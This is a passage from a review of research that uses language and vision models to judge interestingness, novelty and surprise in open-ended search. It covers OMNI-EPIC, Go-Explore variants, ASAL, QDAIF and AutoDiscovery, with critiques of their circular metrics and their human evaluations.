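ANNECS-OMNI uses a foundation model to judge whether learned tasks are interesting, but OMNI-EPIC has already used such a model to check every task it trains on. The score largely repeats that check, so it is no surprise that the tasks pass. For the full system, ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI were identical, which means that the model in the score accepted every task the robot had learned. Faldor and colleagues read this as a sign that all the learned tasks were interesting, but it could equally mean that both checks wrongly accept the same uninteresting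 tasks.

The version without a model of interestingness never had to pass the first check, so the third condition could only lower its score relative to the full system's. Suppose foundation models rated tasks with a colourful setting far too highly. The full system would produce many of these, ANNECS-OMNI would count them all, and its curve would rise as steadily as if the tasks were good. The score could improve while the tasks became duller to people, an example of Goodhart's law.

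Part of the comparison still holds, because the full system also scored significantly higher on plain ANNECS, which involves no judgment of interest. So asking for interesting tasks and keeping an archive helped the system produce more tasks that the robot could learn, which is useful for training robots. But plain ANNECS counts dull tasks too, so it can't show that the system kept producing interesting ones.

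Faldor and colleagues did use models from two different companies, one to propose tasks and one to judge them. This is better than having a model judge its own tasks, but different models often share preferences, as a later section discusses. Avoiding this circularity requires asking people.

In OMNI-EPIC's user study, 50 participants watched videos of the robot, read the task descriptions, and judged whether it had completed each task. Their answers matched the success check 72.7% of the time. The study therefore tests whether the system can tell success from failure, but nobody rated whether the tasks were worth doing.

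Even for success, 72.7% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how much to expect by chance. In the run shown in detail, the robot succeeded at 16 of the 22 tasks it trained on, which is also 72.7%. If the videos came from that run, a viewer who always answered "yes" would have matched the check just as often.

Some of the disagreement may come from the code. According to the description of task 4, the robot succeeds by reaching the far platform, which is three metres wide, but the code requires it to come within 25 centimetres of the platform's centre. A viewer would reasonably say that a robot standing near the edge had succeeded. Such errors affect the rest of the run as well as the score, because the robot's successes and failures determine what the language model sees when it proposes the next task.

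### Beyond human data

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the language model is recalling environments from its training data. They reply that copied environments would still be useful for open-endedness. This is fair for training, since a robot can learn from an existing game as well as from a new one. They also searched online and could not find the same environments, so they believe the system is generating new ones.

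The search is weaker evidence. It makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but a dodgeball arena or a bridge with moving segments can be made entirely of familiar parts even if that exact version isn't on the internet. The prompt also encourages the model to take inspiration from real-world tasks and video games, so familiar parts are to be expected.

Faldor and colleagues hypothesize that longer runs could generate environments endlessly, and that the proposing model and the judge might generalize well beyond human data when they work from a growing archive of discoveries. An archive could help because, after thousands of cycles, it might hold tasks with no counterpart in the training data. The judge would then only have to decide whether a new task adds something to the archive.

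Nobody has tested this, and the current design gives it little chance to work. However large the archive grows, the proposing model and the judge are each given only ten tasks from it. Faldor and colleagues expect future models to read much more of the archive, though they suggest partial knowledge may help creativity, as it can for scientists. Their wording has become more cautious. In the 2024 conference abstract of *OMNI-EPIC*, they wrote that the system "can endlessly create" interesting environments, while in the version for ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, they wrote that it "has the potential to" do so.

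Herrmann and Schmidhuber have a different doubt. They allow that people and advanced AI systems might eventually agree on what is interesting, but see no reason to assume that today's language models are already close to that agreement. If they are right, a larger archive would not be enough, because the judge would still compare new discoveries by the taste it learned from human text. One way to check would be to assess the judge's choices early and late in a very long run, using both people's ratings and the robot's later learning. If the hypothesis is right, the choices should stay good by both measures as the archive moves away from familiar games.

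### Systems that followed

The most direct successor drops the judge. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, share two authors with OMNI-EPIC and criticize it for treating environments as separate challenges. Their system, DiCode, has a language model write new levels for Craftax, a complex game world, to prepare an agent for the full game. It chooses which existing level to build on by a formula:

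learnability = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate on the level. The value is highest at 50% and falls to zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds. The system also favours levels that the agent handles fairly well but whose existing offspring are still too hard for it. The method goes back to measuring what the agent can learn and does not assess whether a level is interesting.

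DiCode's average score in the full game was 17% higher than that of the strongest competing method, and its agents sometimes won late-game fights that earlier methods never won. This is a cleaner test than ANNECS-OMNI because the score comes from the game itself, not from a language model's judgment. But the test requires a fixed game to improve at, and an open-ended system has no such target.

Other systems also use a language model as the judge, but the tasks are not for robots. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that generates families of tasks for language models to perform. A language model is prompted to judge whether each new family is "interestingly new" compared with the three most similar ones in the archive, based on factors such as the novelty of the subject and the difficulty of the tasks.

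In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) leave the choice of game to a person, who describes it in a short prompt. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the game in JavaScript, and an agent can then train on the same file that people play in a web browser. Truong and colleagues argue that agents trained on uninteresting environments are inevitably limited, but their system does not judge which environments are interesting.

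There appears to be no published study in which people rated how interesting the tasks from OMNI-EPIC or these later systems are. Such a study would not be hard to run, because Faldor and colleagues have already built an interface, which they suggest as entertainment, that lets people steer the R2D2 robot through the generated tasks with a keyboard. Players could rate tasks from the full system and from the version without interest judgments, without being told which system each task came from.

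Such a study would need enough players to show how much they agree, because people differ in the tasks they come up with. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compared tasks from people and language models, found that people who place more value on openness to change proposed tasks that were rated higher for novelty and fun.

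## Judging game states, simulated life and creative writing

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC ask a language model whether a task is worth practising. Other researchers use models to judge smaller things, such as a position in a game, a picture of simulated life or a short story, and they don't always ask the model for an opinion. One system measures the distances between a model's representations of pictures. Another takes its score from the probability that a model gives to the answer "yes". Each method can fail in its own way, especially when a search optimizes hard against it.

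### Which saved game to reload

Go-Explore is an algorithm for games in which rewards are rare. It keeps an archive of states it has reached, reloads a promising one, takes random actions from there and saves any state that looks new. Programmers had to write the rules for what counts as promising or new. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the rules checked things like whether the agent had reached a new place or collected more keys.

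*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) gave these decisions to GPT-4. The program sends the model a numbered list of saved states and prompts it to pick the most promising, meaning the most likely to lead to a solution or to more novel states. The program reloads that state and lists what GPT-4 has already tried from there, and GPT-4 chooses one to ten actions, depending on the game. For each resulting state, GPT-4 judges whether it is "interestingly new", which the prompt describes as novel and either relevant to the task or a possible stepping stone to other states. In larger games, the program saves every state and prompts GPT-4 to delete outdated ones.

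Lu and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the player has to turn four numbers into 24 by arithmetic, so 4, 9, 10 and 13 could become (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A state is the set of numbers left at that point. The system solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations, and got there 70.8% faster than depth-first search, which follows one line of attempts to its end before starting another. The other problems came from BabyAI, the grid world that OMNI also used, and TextWorld, a collection of text adventures. To find out which decisions mattered, Lu and colleagues took GPT-4 out of one stage at a time:

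| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, putting one object next to another | TextWorld, cooking a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at every stage | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of state to reload | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every state saved | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| GPT-4 at no stage | 61% | 4% | 0% |

GPT-4's choice of actions made the most difference, and choosing actions well is mainly skill at the game. Its judgments about which states to reload or keep mattered less, though with random reloading the success rate in BabyAI fell from 84% to 48%. The BabyAI and TextWorld figures come from 25 attempts each, so some of the smaller drops could be chance. Lu and colleagues also report beating the original Go-Explore, but the version they tested chose states only by how rarely it had visited them, and it had a few hundred random actions where the original used millions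 or billions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether GPT-4 judges states better than good hand-written rules do.

The score comes from the game, as in the tests of DiCode. But every game has a fixed goal, which the prompt describes, so an interesting state here is mostly one that helps reach that goal. Lu and colleagues credit the results to a human sense of interestingness that the model has absorbed, but they report no comparison between GPT-4's choices and human players' choices.

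A model's verdict in words also depends on the prompt. When Lu and colleagues removed the worked examples and hints from their prompts, the success rate fell from 100% to 96% in the Game of 24, from 84% to 68% in BabyAI and from 92% to 72% in the cooking game. They call this loss modest compared with the baselines, but no baseline lost more than 8 points in the cooking game. The hints covered how to play as well as what to notice, so the test can't show how much of the loss came from worse judgment.

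Lu and colleagues hope that the model will recognize lucky discoveries that no programmer anticipated. They also warn that if a model had a bias against anything purple, the agent would never explore purple states. They saw no such problem in their experiments, but a success rate would reveal it only if the agent had to pass through something purple to reach the goal.

### Novelty as distance between pictures

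Researchers in artificial life build simulated worlds with simple rules and look for lifelike behaviour in them. They have mostly relied on hunches and trial and error to find good rules. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASAL, a system that searches through possible worlds automatically, without prompting a model to judge what is interesting.

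ASAL relies mainly on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learned from captioned images on the internet. CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into an embedding, and its training moved each picture close to its own caption and away from other captions. ASAL runs a simulation, takes pictures of it at various moments and compares the embeddings. It can search for three things:

target match = average similarity between the picture at each chosen moment and the prompt for that moment (higher is better)

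repetition = average, over moments, of the highest similarity between the picture and any earlier picture (lower is better)

crowding = average, over simulations, of the highest similarity between one simulation's picture and any other's (lower is better)

The target match requires a person to describe what they want. For example, with the prompts "one cell" and then "two cells", the search found rules under which a cell copies itself. The other two scores are forms of novelty search that measure distance between CLIP embeddings.

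Kumar and colleagues tested the repetition score on variants of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. For each of the nine possible counts, the rules specify whether a dead cell comes to life and whether a live one survives. That makes 18 yes-or-no decisions and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of rules, few enough for ASAL to try them all. It ran each set from 256 random starting grids for 2,048 steps and compared pictures from 32 moments.

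The Game of Life ranked in the top 5% of rule sets. This is the nearest thing in the paper to a check against human interest, because people have been studying the game since 1970. It is encouraging, but it is a single example, and the top 5% includes about 13,000 rule sets. Kumar and colleagues also show that the best-scoring rules travel further through CLIP's space than the Game of Life does, but the search had selected them for that.

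For the crowding score, they evolved a population of 8,192 simulations for 100,000 rounds, adding 32 mutated copies each round and removing the 32 closest to their neighbours. In Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life, the search produced forms that look like cells and bacteria under a microscope. In a simulation of bird-like objects, it produced the familiar flocking, along with snaking and circling. They repeated the search with DINOv2, a model trained only on images, and with raw pixels. Judging by eye, they considered CLIP slightly better than DINOv2 at producing the kind of diversity people notice, and both much better than pixels. They report no ratings from other people.

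It makes sense that the pixel measure did badly, because it would treat television static as endlessly new. CLIP probably represents all static similarly, since captions would describe it the same way each time. But this means CLIP can also miss differences that captions rarely mention. ASAL gives CLIP still pictures, so two creatures that look alike but move differently may count as the same.

Like OMNI-EPIC's cell coverage, distance between pictures can't show whether a new thing is worth having. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026) uses an open version of CLIP to measure how novel pictures and prompts are, by estimating how improbable each would be given entries from other contests. The paper cautions that this captures statistical unusualness, which need not mean aesthetic or semantic value. Kumar and colleagues seem to have had a similar worry when they left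 neural cellular automata, in which a neural network sets the rules, out of the repetition search. They suspected that such a flexible system might not produce meaningful structure.

### Giving the model more of the choice

In ASAL, a person writes any target prompts. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASAL++, in which a second model, Google's small Gemma-3, proposes the next target from a video of the current simulation. ASAL then searches for a simulation that matches. In one version the simulation has to match only the newest prompt, and in the other it has to match every prompt so far, in order.

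They ran both versions for eight rounds in Lenia, from nine starting prompts such as "a caterpillar" and "a pepperoni pizza". They scored each simulation by how much its pictures differed from its own earlier ones. Between the first round and the last, this score rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 with only the newest prompt as a target. With the whole list as a target, it rose by 0.002 ± 0.004, no clear gain. Both changes are measured in CLIP's space, so neither shows that a person would find the later simulations more interesting.

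Gemma-3's suggestions leaned towards biology whatever the starting point. After the pepperoni pizza, it proposed "pulsating bioluminescence". Baid and colleagues suspect that Lenia is associated with biology in the model's training data, which would be a familiarity bias. But their instructions may be partly responsible, because the printed prompt for the second version describes an artificial life simulation, compares earlier prompts to ecological niches and asks for lifelike behaviour. The model also got stuck when it could read its earlier prompts. In the run that began with "a flower", it repeated the word "fragment" in each of the last four rounds.

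Kumar also worked on *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), which compares models with people more directly. It rebuilds Picbreeder, a website where, from 2008 to about 2016, visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Visitors could publish the results for others to continue from, and there was no overall goal. The new version replaces the visitors with vision-language models, which read both pictures and text. In each session, a model starts from a published or random picture, chooses parents from 15 candidates at a time for 20 generations, then publishes a picture with a title. Other copies of the model rate the published pictures from 1 to 5.

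Earle and colleagues found the human collection of 9,758 pictures more evocative and diverse than the models' collections, and thought people took bigger leaps. One human line of pictures went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. A comparable line from the models went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. These are impressions from looking at samples, not panel ratings.

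The models did less well on numerical measures than in that comparison. When Earle and colleagues replaced all the models' selections with random ones, the variety of the collection hardly changed. A measure of how different the pictures looked went from 0.614 to 0.610, and one based on captions went from 0.696 to 0.700. The models' selections did better only on how closely the collection matched a list of 1,824 common objects, at 0.087 against 0.082. So the models' selections seem to have made the pictures slightly more recognizable but no more varied. A preference for the familiar would have this effect, although people also like recognizable pictures.

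Giving the models up to 1,000 different personalities raised both measures of variety, to 0.665 and 0.734, and did not hurt the match with common objects. But Earle and colleagues report that nondescript, noisy pictures then spread through the collection, and that some may be adversarial, meaning that a model identifies them as something a person would not see. The scores improved while part of the collection got worse, as Goodhart's law predicts.

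More memory did not help much either. Models that could read their last ten steps produced less varied pictures than models that could read only the last one (0.512 against 0.614), and reading the full history raised the score only to 0.595. These results and those from ASAL++ give some reason to doubt that OMNI-EPIC's judge would improve much by reading more of its archive.

### Scoring stories by the probability of "yes"

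*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applies language models to creative writing, where nobody has a formula for quality. All four people who wrote *OMNI* also worked on the paper. Its system, QDAIF, keeps a row of 20 bins, which might run from horror to romance, and tries to fill each one with the best text it can find.

QDAIF starts from three texts written by hand. In each round, it puts existing texts into a prompt as examples, and a language model writes a new one in the same vein. Another model then answers two questions about the new text. One asks whether it is a good text on the requested topic, yes or no. The quality score comes from the probability the model gives to one answer compared with the other, so a confident "yes" scores higher than a hesitant one. The other question offers two categories, such as romance and horror, and the probabilities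 decide which bin the text belongs in. If the bin is empty or holds a lower-scoring text, the new text takes the place. Researchers summarize the result with a standard measure:

QD score = sum, over all bins, of the highest quality score in the bin

Bradley and colleagues ran QDAIF for 2,000 rounds on opinions about eating vegetables and on stories about a spy and a politician. It scored significantly higher than four simpler methods on every version of the task. They also had GPT-4 write poems in 25 combinations of genre and tone and rate them out of ten. After 200 rounds the QD score was 130 out of 250, against 76 for 200 poems that GPT-4 wrote without direction. However, asking GPT-4 for a good poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone did about as well as the best version of the search.

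The QD score is circular in the same way as ANNECS-OMNI, because it adds up the judging model's own ratings. Unlike most of the work described so far, this project included a proper check. Six people, all co-authors or their colleagues, rated texts from the opinion and story experiments without knowing which method had produced them. Two people rated each text, for a total of 280 ratings.

When sorting texts into three categories, the model agreed with a given person 73% of the time, as often as two people agreed with each other. When both people chose the same category, the model matched them 82% of the time.

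The ratings for quality, on a scale of 1 to 5, were less favourable to the search:

| How the texts were produced | Average human rating |
|---|---|
| Continuing from three fixed examples, with no search | 4.1 |
| QDAIF, starting from the same examples | 3.9 |
| Search for the model's quality score alone | 3.5 |
| QDAIF, starting without examples | 2.2 |

Each row is based on about 15 texts, so small differences mean little. But people rated the texts from the search that optimized only for the model's score lower than texts produced without any search. When Bradley and colleagues recalculated the QD score from human ratings, QDAIF's lead over fixed examples almost disappeared (0.772 against 0.767). QDAIF did help if the goal was varied texts, because it matched the fixed examples on this measure despite a lower average rating.

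### Texts written for the scorer

The bottom row of the table is the clearest case of a search exploiting its judge. QDAIF got similar QD scores from the model with or without starting examples, but people rated the texts 3.9 with examples and 2.2 without. Bradley and colleagues suspect that, without good examples, the search drifted towards strange texts that the model scored highly.

Bradley and colleagues found the same pattern at the top of the scale. Across most of the range, texts that the model scored higher also got higher ratings from people, but this relationship disappeared among texts scoring between 0.995 and 1. They think the search may have found phrasings that raise the probability of "yes" without improving the text. An open-ended search keeps its highest scorers and builds on them, so the judge's errors matter most at the top of the scale. They suggest using several models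 as judges, which would help only if the models make different errors.

The fixed categories caused a separate problem. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. A human author would care about that interaction, but the grid didn't reward it. One remedy they propose is to ask a language model which kinds of variety people would care about.

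### Asking in words or measuring distance

Bradley and colleagues also compared the two main ways of getting a judgment from a model by rerunning the vegetable experiment with an embedding model in place of the questions. They scored a text's quality by its similarity to the sentence "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and assigned its category by whether it was closer to a description of a positive or a negative opinion.

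Bradley and colleagues tried four setups with each kind of judge. In every one, people preferred the texts from the search that used questions, rating them 1.7 to 4.3, against 1.3 to 2.3 for the embedding search, though each rating covers only five texts. They also found that the embedding search did badly because its highest-scoring texts had become very similar to the query sentence. This weakness is predictable, because the text closest to a query is the query itself, so a search that rewards closeness will move toward it.

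ASAL's target search also rewards closeness to a prompt, so it could have the same problem. This is somewhat less likely because a simulation can't write the word "caterpillar" as easily as a language model can, and has to make a picture that CLIP places near the word. ASAL's repetition and crowding scores have no prompt to copy, but a search could still exploit them with pictures that CLIP places far apart and that look much the same to a person.

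Questions put to a model in words are harder to satisfy by copying, but the model's answers change with the prompt. Bradley and colleagues added examples to the prompt that sorted stories into romance and horror. The model's categories matched people's 80% of the time with no examples, and 50%, 67% and 57% of the time with two, four and eight examples. Yet people rated the stories from the runs with four and eight examples higher, at 3.9 and 4.0 compared with 3.4. Bradley and colleagues note that the order and wording of the examples could also have affected these results.

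## AutoDiscovery: surprise to a language model as a stand-in for human surprise

The model judges described so far gave opinions about quality, which no fact could show to be right or wrong. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) ask a language model the easier question of whether a given statement is true. They ask it before and after the model sees the result of an analysis. If the answers change enough, they count the result as a surprise, and their system searches a dataset for hypotheses that surprise the model in this sense.

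Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise partly because they distrust ratings of interest. They argue that interest is subjective and that even scientists often disagree when they judge research, so automated ratings would be unreliable. However, the system's prompt for proposing experiments still asks for a "creative and interesting" experiment.

The user supplies a dataset, a description of it and a budget, but no research question. A language model plans an experiment, which here means an analysis of the existing data, and then writes a hypothesis that predicts the outcome. In further calls, the model writes the Python code, interprets the output and checks that the analysis followed the plan.

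### Turning answers into a belief

To estimate the model's belief, the program asks GPT-4o 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, at a setting that lets the answers vary. It turns the counts of yes and no answers into a Beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each value from 0 to 1 is to be the probability that the hypothesis is true. The curve's two parameters work as tallies for and against the hypothesis, and both start at 1, meaning no opinion.

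prior = Beta(1 + yes before, 1 + no before)

posterior = Beta(1 + yes before + yes after, 1 + no before + no after)

The average of the curve is the first tally divided by the sum of the two. Suppose the program queries the model only four times before the analysis and four times after. Before the analysis, the model answers yes three times and no once, which gives Beta(4, 2) and an average belief of 0.67. After seeing the result, it answers no all four times, which gives Beta(4, 6) and an average of 0.40.

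Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two curves, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average, weighted by the posterior, of the logarithm of the ratio between the curves:

surprise = ∫ posterior(θ) × ln[posterior(θ) / prior(θ)] dθ

The surprise is zero when the curves are identical and positive otherwise. In the example, the prior is 20θ³(1 − θ) and the posterior is 504θ³(1 − θ)⁵. The posterior divided by the prior is 25.2(1 − θ)⁴, and the logarithm of that is 3.23 + 4 ln(1 − θ). Under the posterior, ln(1 − θ) averages −0.55, so the surprise is 3.23 − 2.18, or about 1.04.

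If the model had answered yes all four times after the analysis, the average would have risen to 0.80 and the divergence would have been 0.34. But Agarwal and colleagues count a surprise only if the average belief reaches or crosses 0.5, so this result would score 0. The search reward is 1 for a surprise and 0 otherwise, regardless of the size of the divergence.

The rule counts tiny changes in belief on open questions as surprising but barely detects the reversal of a firm belief, which would usually be the bigger discovery. If the model answers yes all 30 times beforehand, the result counts as surprising only if it answers no all 30 times afterwards, which brings the average down to exactly 0.5. If it is split 15 to 15 beforehand, a split of 16 to 14 afterwards is enough. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) makes a related objection to Bayesian surprise in general. It argues that the measure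 can overlook rare but meaningful anomalies because each observation moves the belief less as data accumulate.

In a February 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the divergence with the change in average belief, which they found sufficient and easier to interpret. They also made the reward grow with the size of the change, and replaced yes and no with five options from "definitely false" to "definitely true". With only yes and no to choose from, a model that moderately favours a hypothesis may answer yes nearly every time and so appear almost certain.

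AutoDiscovery keeps the explicit step that combines the two sets of answers because the model does not do this well by itself. GPT-4o's average belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. After it read 25 facts for and 25 against, its answers alone gave 0.51, as if it had no prior belief, whereas the formula gave 0.74.

### Searching a tree of hypotheses

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the hypotheses and results above it. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs, to decide where to add the next one. Starting at the top, the program follows the branch with the highest priority:

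priority = (surprises in the branch / visits to the branch) + C × √(2 ln(visits to its parent) / visits to the branch)

The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises, and the second favours branches the program has rarely tried. The constant C sets the weight of the second term. When the program reaches a hypothesis with room for another follow-up, the language model writes one, the system tests it, and the result updates the counts all the way up the tree. A hypothesis is allowed more follow-ups as it gets more visits, so the search doesn't use up its budget on variations of one idea.

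Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a limit of 500 hypotheses per dataset. They compared it with four alternatives that used the same model. One proposed every hypothesis independently, and another built a single chain of hypotheses. The other two also searched trees: one always followed the best branch so far, and the other kept the best eight hypotheses at each level. AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than these alternatives and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, always following the best branch worked as well as AutoDiscovery.

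The gain measures how well the program searches, since the same kind of model supplies the reward and the score. Surprises are also fairly easy to find. A simple program that ran standard statistical tests, and used a language model only to phrase and score the results, produced an average of 109 distinct surprises, though its findings were shallow.

### What people expected

The human check is more informative. Agarwal and colleagues used Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, to recruit people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field. Three people completed each questionnaire, which covered 20 hypotheses about one dataset. They used sliders to rate how likely each hypothesis was to be true, whether knowing the answer would be useful to them or to science, and whether the hypothesis was interesting.

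The paper does not give the number of raters. It mentions more than 500 hypotheses in one place and 1,620 in another. The larger number may count ratings, since 540 hypotheses rated by three people each would make 1,620. That would mean 81 questionnaires, and one person could have filled in several.

Agarwal and colleagues presumably measured human surprise by comparing each person's belief with what the analysis found, since they didn't ask anyone whether a result was surprising. By their measure, 67% of the findings that surprised the model also surprised people (95% confidence interval 63% to 71%). They describe the raters as domain experts but recruited them by degree, not by knowledge of the dataset's field. The figure was similar for raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the dataset (64%, 66% and 62%). All three are below 67%, so the overall figure can't be an ordinary average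 of them and must come from a different calculation.

They also ran the search with three other rewards, each based on asking the model a direct question about a hypothesis:

| Reward guiding the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked about surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked about interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
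| Model asked about usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Much of the large gap in the first column probably follows from the method. Bayesian surprise uses the result of the analysis and keeps the cases where that result contradicts the model's expectation. If the model and the raters expect roughly the same things, the result will usually contradict the raters' expectations too. By contrast, the sample question for the interest reward, "is this hypothesis interesting to you?", concerns only the hypothesis. So the 67% is good evidence that GPT-4o shares many of the expectations of educated people, but little evidence about whether it can recognise a good question.

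The agreement also shows only how often people were surprised when the model was, not how many findings would have surprised people but left the model's answers unchanged.

The other two columns barely vary. People found the hypotheses from a search guided by surprise no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness lack a clear meaning and make poor rewards. Another explanation is that raters scored any sensible hypothesis at about three quarters. They also judged the hypotheses without seeing results, which may have hidden differences between them.

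### Surprising and worthwhile

A result is surprising if it differs from what people expected, and worthwhile if knowing it would change what they do or investigate next. A correlation between house numbers and the length of street names would surprise almost anyone but be of no use. A trial confirming that a promising vaccine works would be very useful even if it surprised nobody.

There is still a good case for using a language model to measure surprise. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and people write down what they believe far more often than they explain which questions deserve an answer. So a model may have learned common expectations better than common taste. A bias towards familiar ideas also does less harm when measuring surprise than when rating interest, because a system that looks for violated expectations needs a model that knows what most people believe.

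But mistakes and quirks of the data violate expectations too. Agarwal and colleagues found that surprises more often moved the model from believing a hypothesis to doubting it than the reverse. So the typical surprise is a plausible hypothesis that the data didn't support. That can happen even when the hypothesis is true, if there is too little data.

One of AutoDiscovery's sample outputs shows how this could happen. The program used records from 80 brain donors to test whether education changes the link between Alzheimer's pathology and scores on a cognitive test. It found no such effect (p = 0.98), but the software warned that the variables might overlap too much to separate. The result doesn't show whether the effect is absent or the data are too thin to reveal it, yet a language model that expected the effect might well have changed its answers.

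The search could drift towards such cases, as Goodhart's law would predict. The prompt for proposing experiments encourages analyses of subsets of the data, which have fewer records. The system also tests up to 500 hypotheses on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the effects existed, 500 tests at the usual 5% level would still give about 25 false positives.

Agarwal and colleagues had two of their team examine 175 analyses from one dataset, and the two judged about 98% to be valid tests, faithfully carried out. Serious errors therefore seem rare, although they may be more common among the surprises, because an error often produces a strange result. A correct analysis of too little data would also pass this check.

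*Searching for What Matters* (2026) gives a sense of how often patterns in data mislead an agent. Its benchmark has 15 artificial datasets with 351 planted causes, along with decoys that correlate with the outcome without affecting it. Agents see only the data, and the evaluator then tests their claims by changing the relevant variables in the simulated world. The best agent's claims passed 47% of the time. Some of the failures were partly right, since a claim normally had to state the size of the effect to within 10%.

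The model's training data causes a different problem. Many of AutoDiscovery's datasets come from published studies, which GPT-4o may have seen. If so, a result that astonished a field when it was published would earn no reward, though it would still surprise most people outside that field. Agarwal and colleagues accept that surprising the model is only a proxy for novelty to people, and suggest adding citations and other evidence from the literature. This would make the model's expectations more like a specialist's, and perhaps less like those of the people who took part in the study.

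### Later tests

AutoDiscovery asks the model for its prior belief about each hypothesis without telling it what the search has already found. If the search finds that income does not predict weight in a dataset, it may then get a second reward for much the same discovery by testing whether income predicts weight among women.

In a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior. Of the original surprises, 53.5% disappeared, while new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared, for a net fall of 37.5%. Specialists agreed that earlier findings were informative for 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science, so those surprises may not have been real.

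Rewarding only the surprises that remained did not help the search find more of them. The number found rose by about 31% when the system also discarded hypotheses that earlier findings had settled, removed duplicates and favoured hypotheses far from those already tested. Favouring distant hypotheses is close to novelty search, so surprise alone was not enough to keep the system from repeating itself. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the new method may also suppress ideas that deserve a second look when the evidence conflicts.

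In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to calling language-model agents curious. Drawing on research that replaced surprise with learning progress as a reward, they argue that a curious agent must improve its predictions from what it observes, choose actions that it expects to improve them, and keep the improvement. The original AutoDiscovery does not meet these conditions, because its prior comes from the same unchanged model after 500 experiments as after one. Showing the model earlier findings partly addresses this, and Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether learning within a prompt could count.

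In February 2026 the Allen Institute for AI, where several of the authors work, released a hosted version. Majumder and Agarwal reported in an update to *AutoDS* (2025), their announcement of the prototype, that researchers in cancer genomics, marine ecology and social science were already using it. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes an oncologist who praised its ability to reveal discoveries "hiding in plain sight". Endorsements like these don't show how many of the findings hold up.

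An independent comparison was less favourable. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) gave AutoDiscovery and four other systems 40 datasets with no research question. A language model scored each claim from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supported it, and separately for how much it added beyond a basic analysis. Of AutoDiscovery's 387 claims, 36 scored at least 4 on both. A plain agent with the same underlying model and no special search produced 47 such claims out of 381. On average, AutoDiscovery's claims scored slightly higher than the plain agent's for added value (2.59 against 2.47) but lower for support (3.70 against 4.22).

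The judge's scores correlated fairly well with those of two annotators with doctoral-level training (rank correlations of 0.78 for value and 0.69 for support), though the annotators agreed with each other more closely (0.86 and 0.81). Chen and colleagues were also testing their own system, which did best, with 64 good claims out of 261. That system also uses surprise, but as a cue for further investigation rather than as a reward. The comparison may understate what AutoDiscovery can do, because each system could run code only 40 times per dataset, which gives a tree search designed for 500 hypotheses little chance to find its best branches.

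## Mathematics problems and games: model ratings compared with people's

In a study released in November 2025 and revised in 2026, Mishra and colleagues compared language models' ratings of competition mathematics problems with people's. They recruited 63 people with college-level mathematics through Prolific. Each person rated ten problems for interest and difficulty, on scales from 0 to 100, after thinking about each one for at least a minute. Participants could interpret "interesting" however they wished, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that a problem is new or worth pursuing, as it would under OMNI's definition.

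The study used 18 problems. Everyone saw the same two controls: a hard system of equations, and "What is 28 + 13?", which helped to catch careless raters. The other 16 formed eight pairs, each made up of a problem from the American Mathematics Competitions and a version of it that the researchers had altered by hand. In one original, Lucius counts backward from 100 by sevens and the reader has to find his tenth number. In the altered version, the reader has to find his fifth. Each person saw one problem from each pair. Twelve language models from five families then rated all 18 problems, each giving 20 answers per problem.

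### Agreement on the average

The researchers averaged people's ratings for each problem, did the same for each model, and compared the two lists:

R² = (correlation between the model's averages and people's averages)²

R² is 0 when the two lists have no straight-line relationship and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. It ignores the overall level, so a model that rated every problem 20 points too high could still score 1.

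For interest, the models scored between about 0.48 and 0.78, and Mistral's models did best. To estimate the human agreement ceiling, the researchers repeatedly split the people into two random halves and compared the halves' averages, which gave an R² of 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.87). The best models therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

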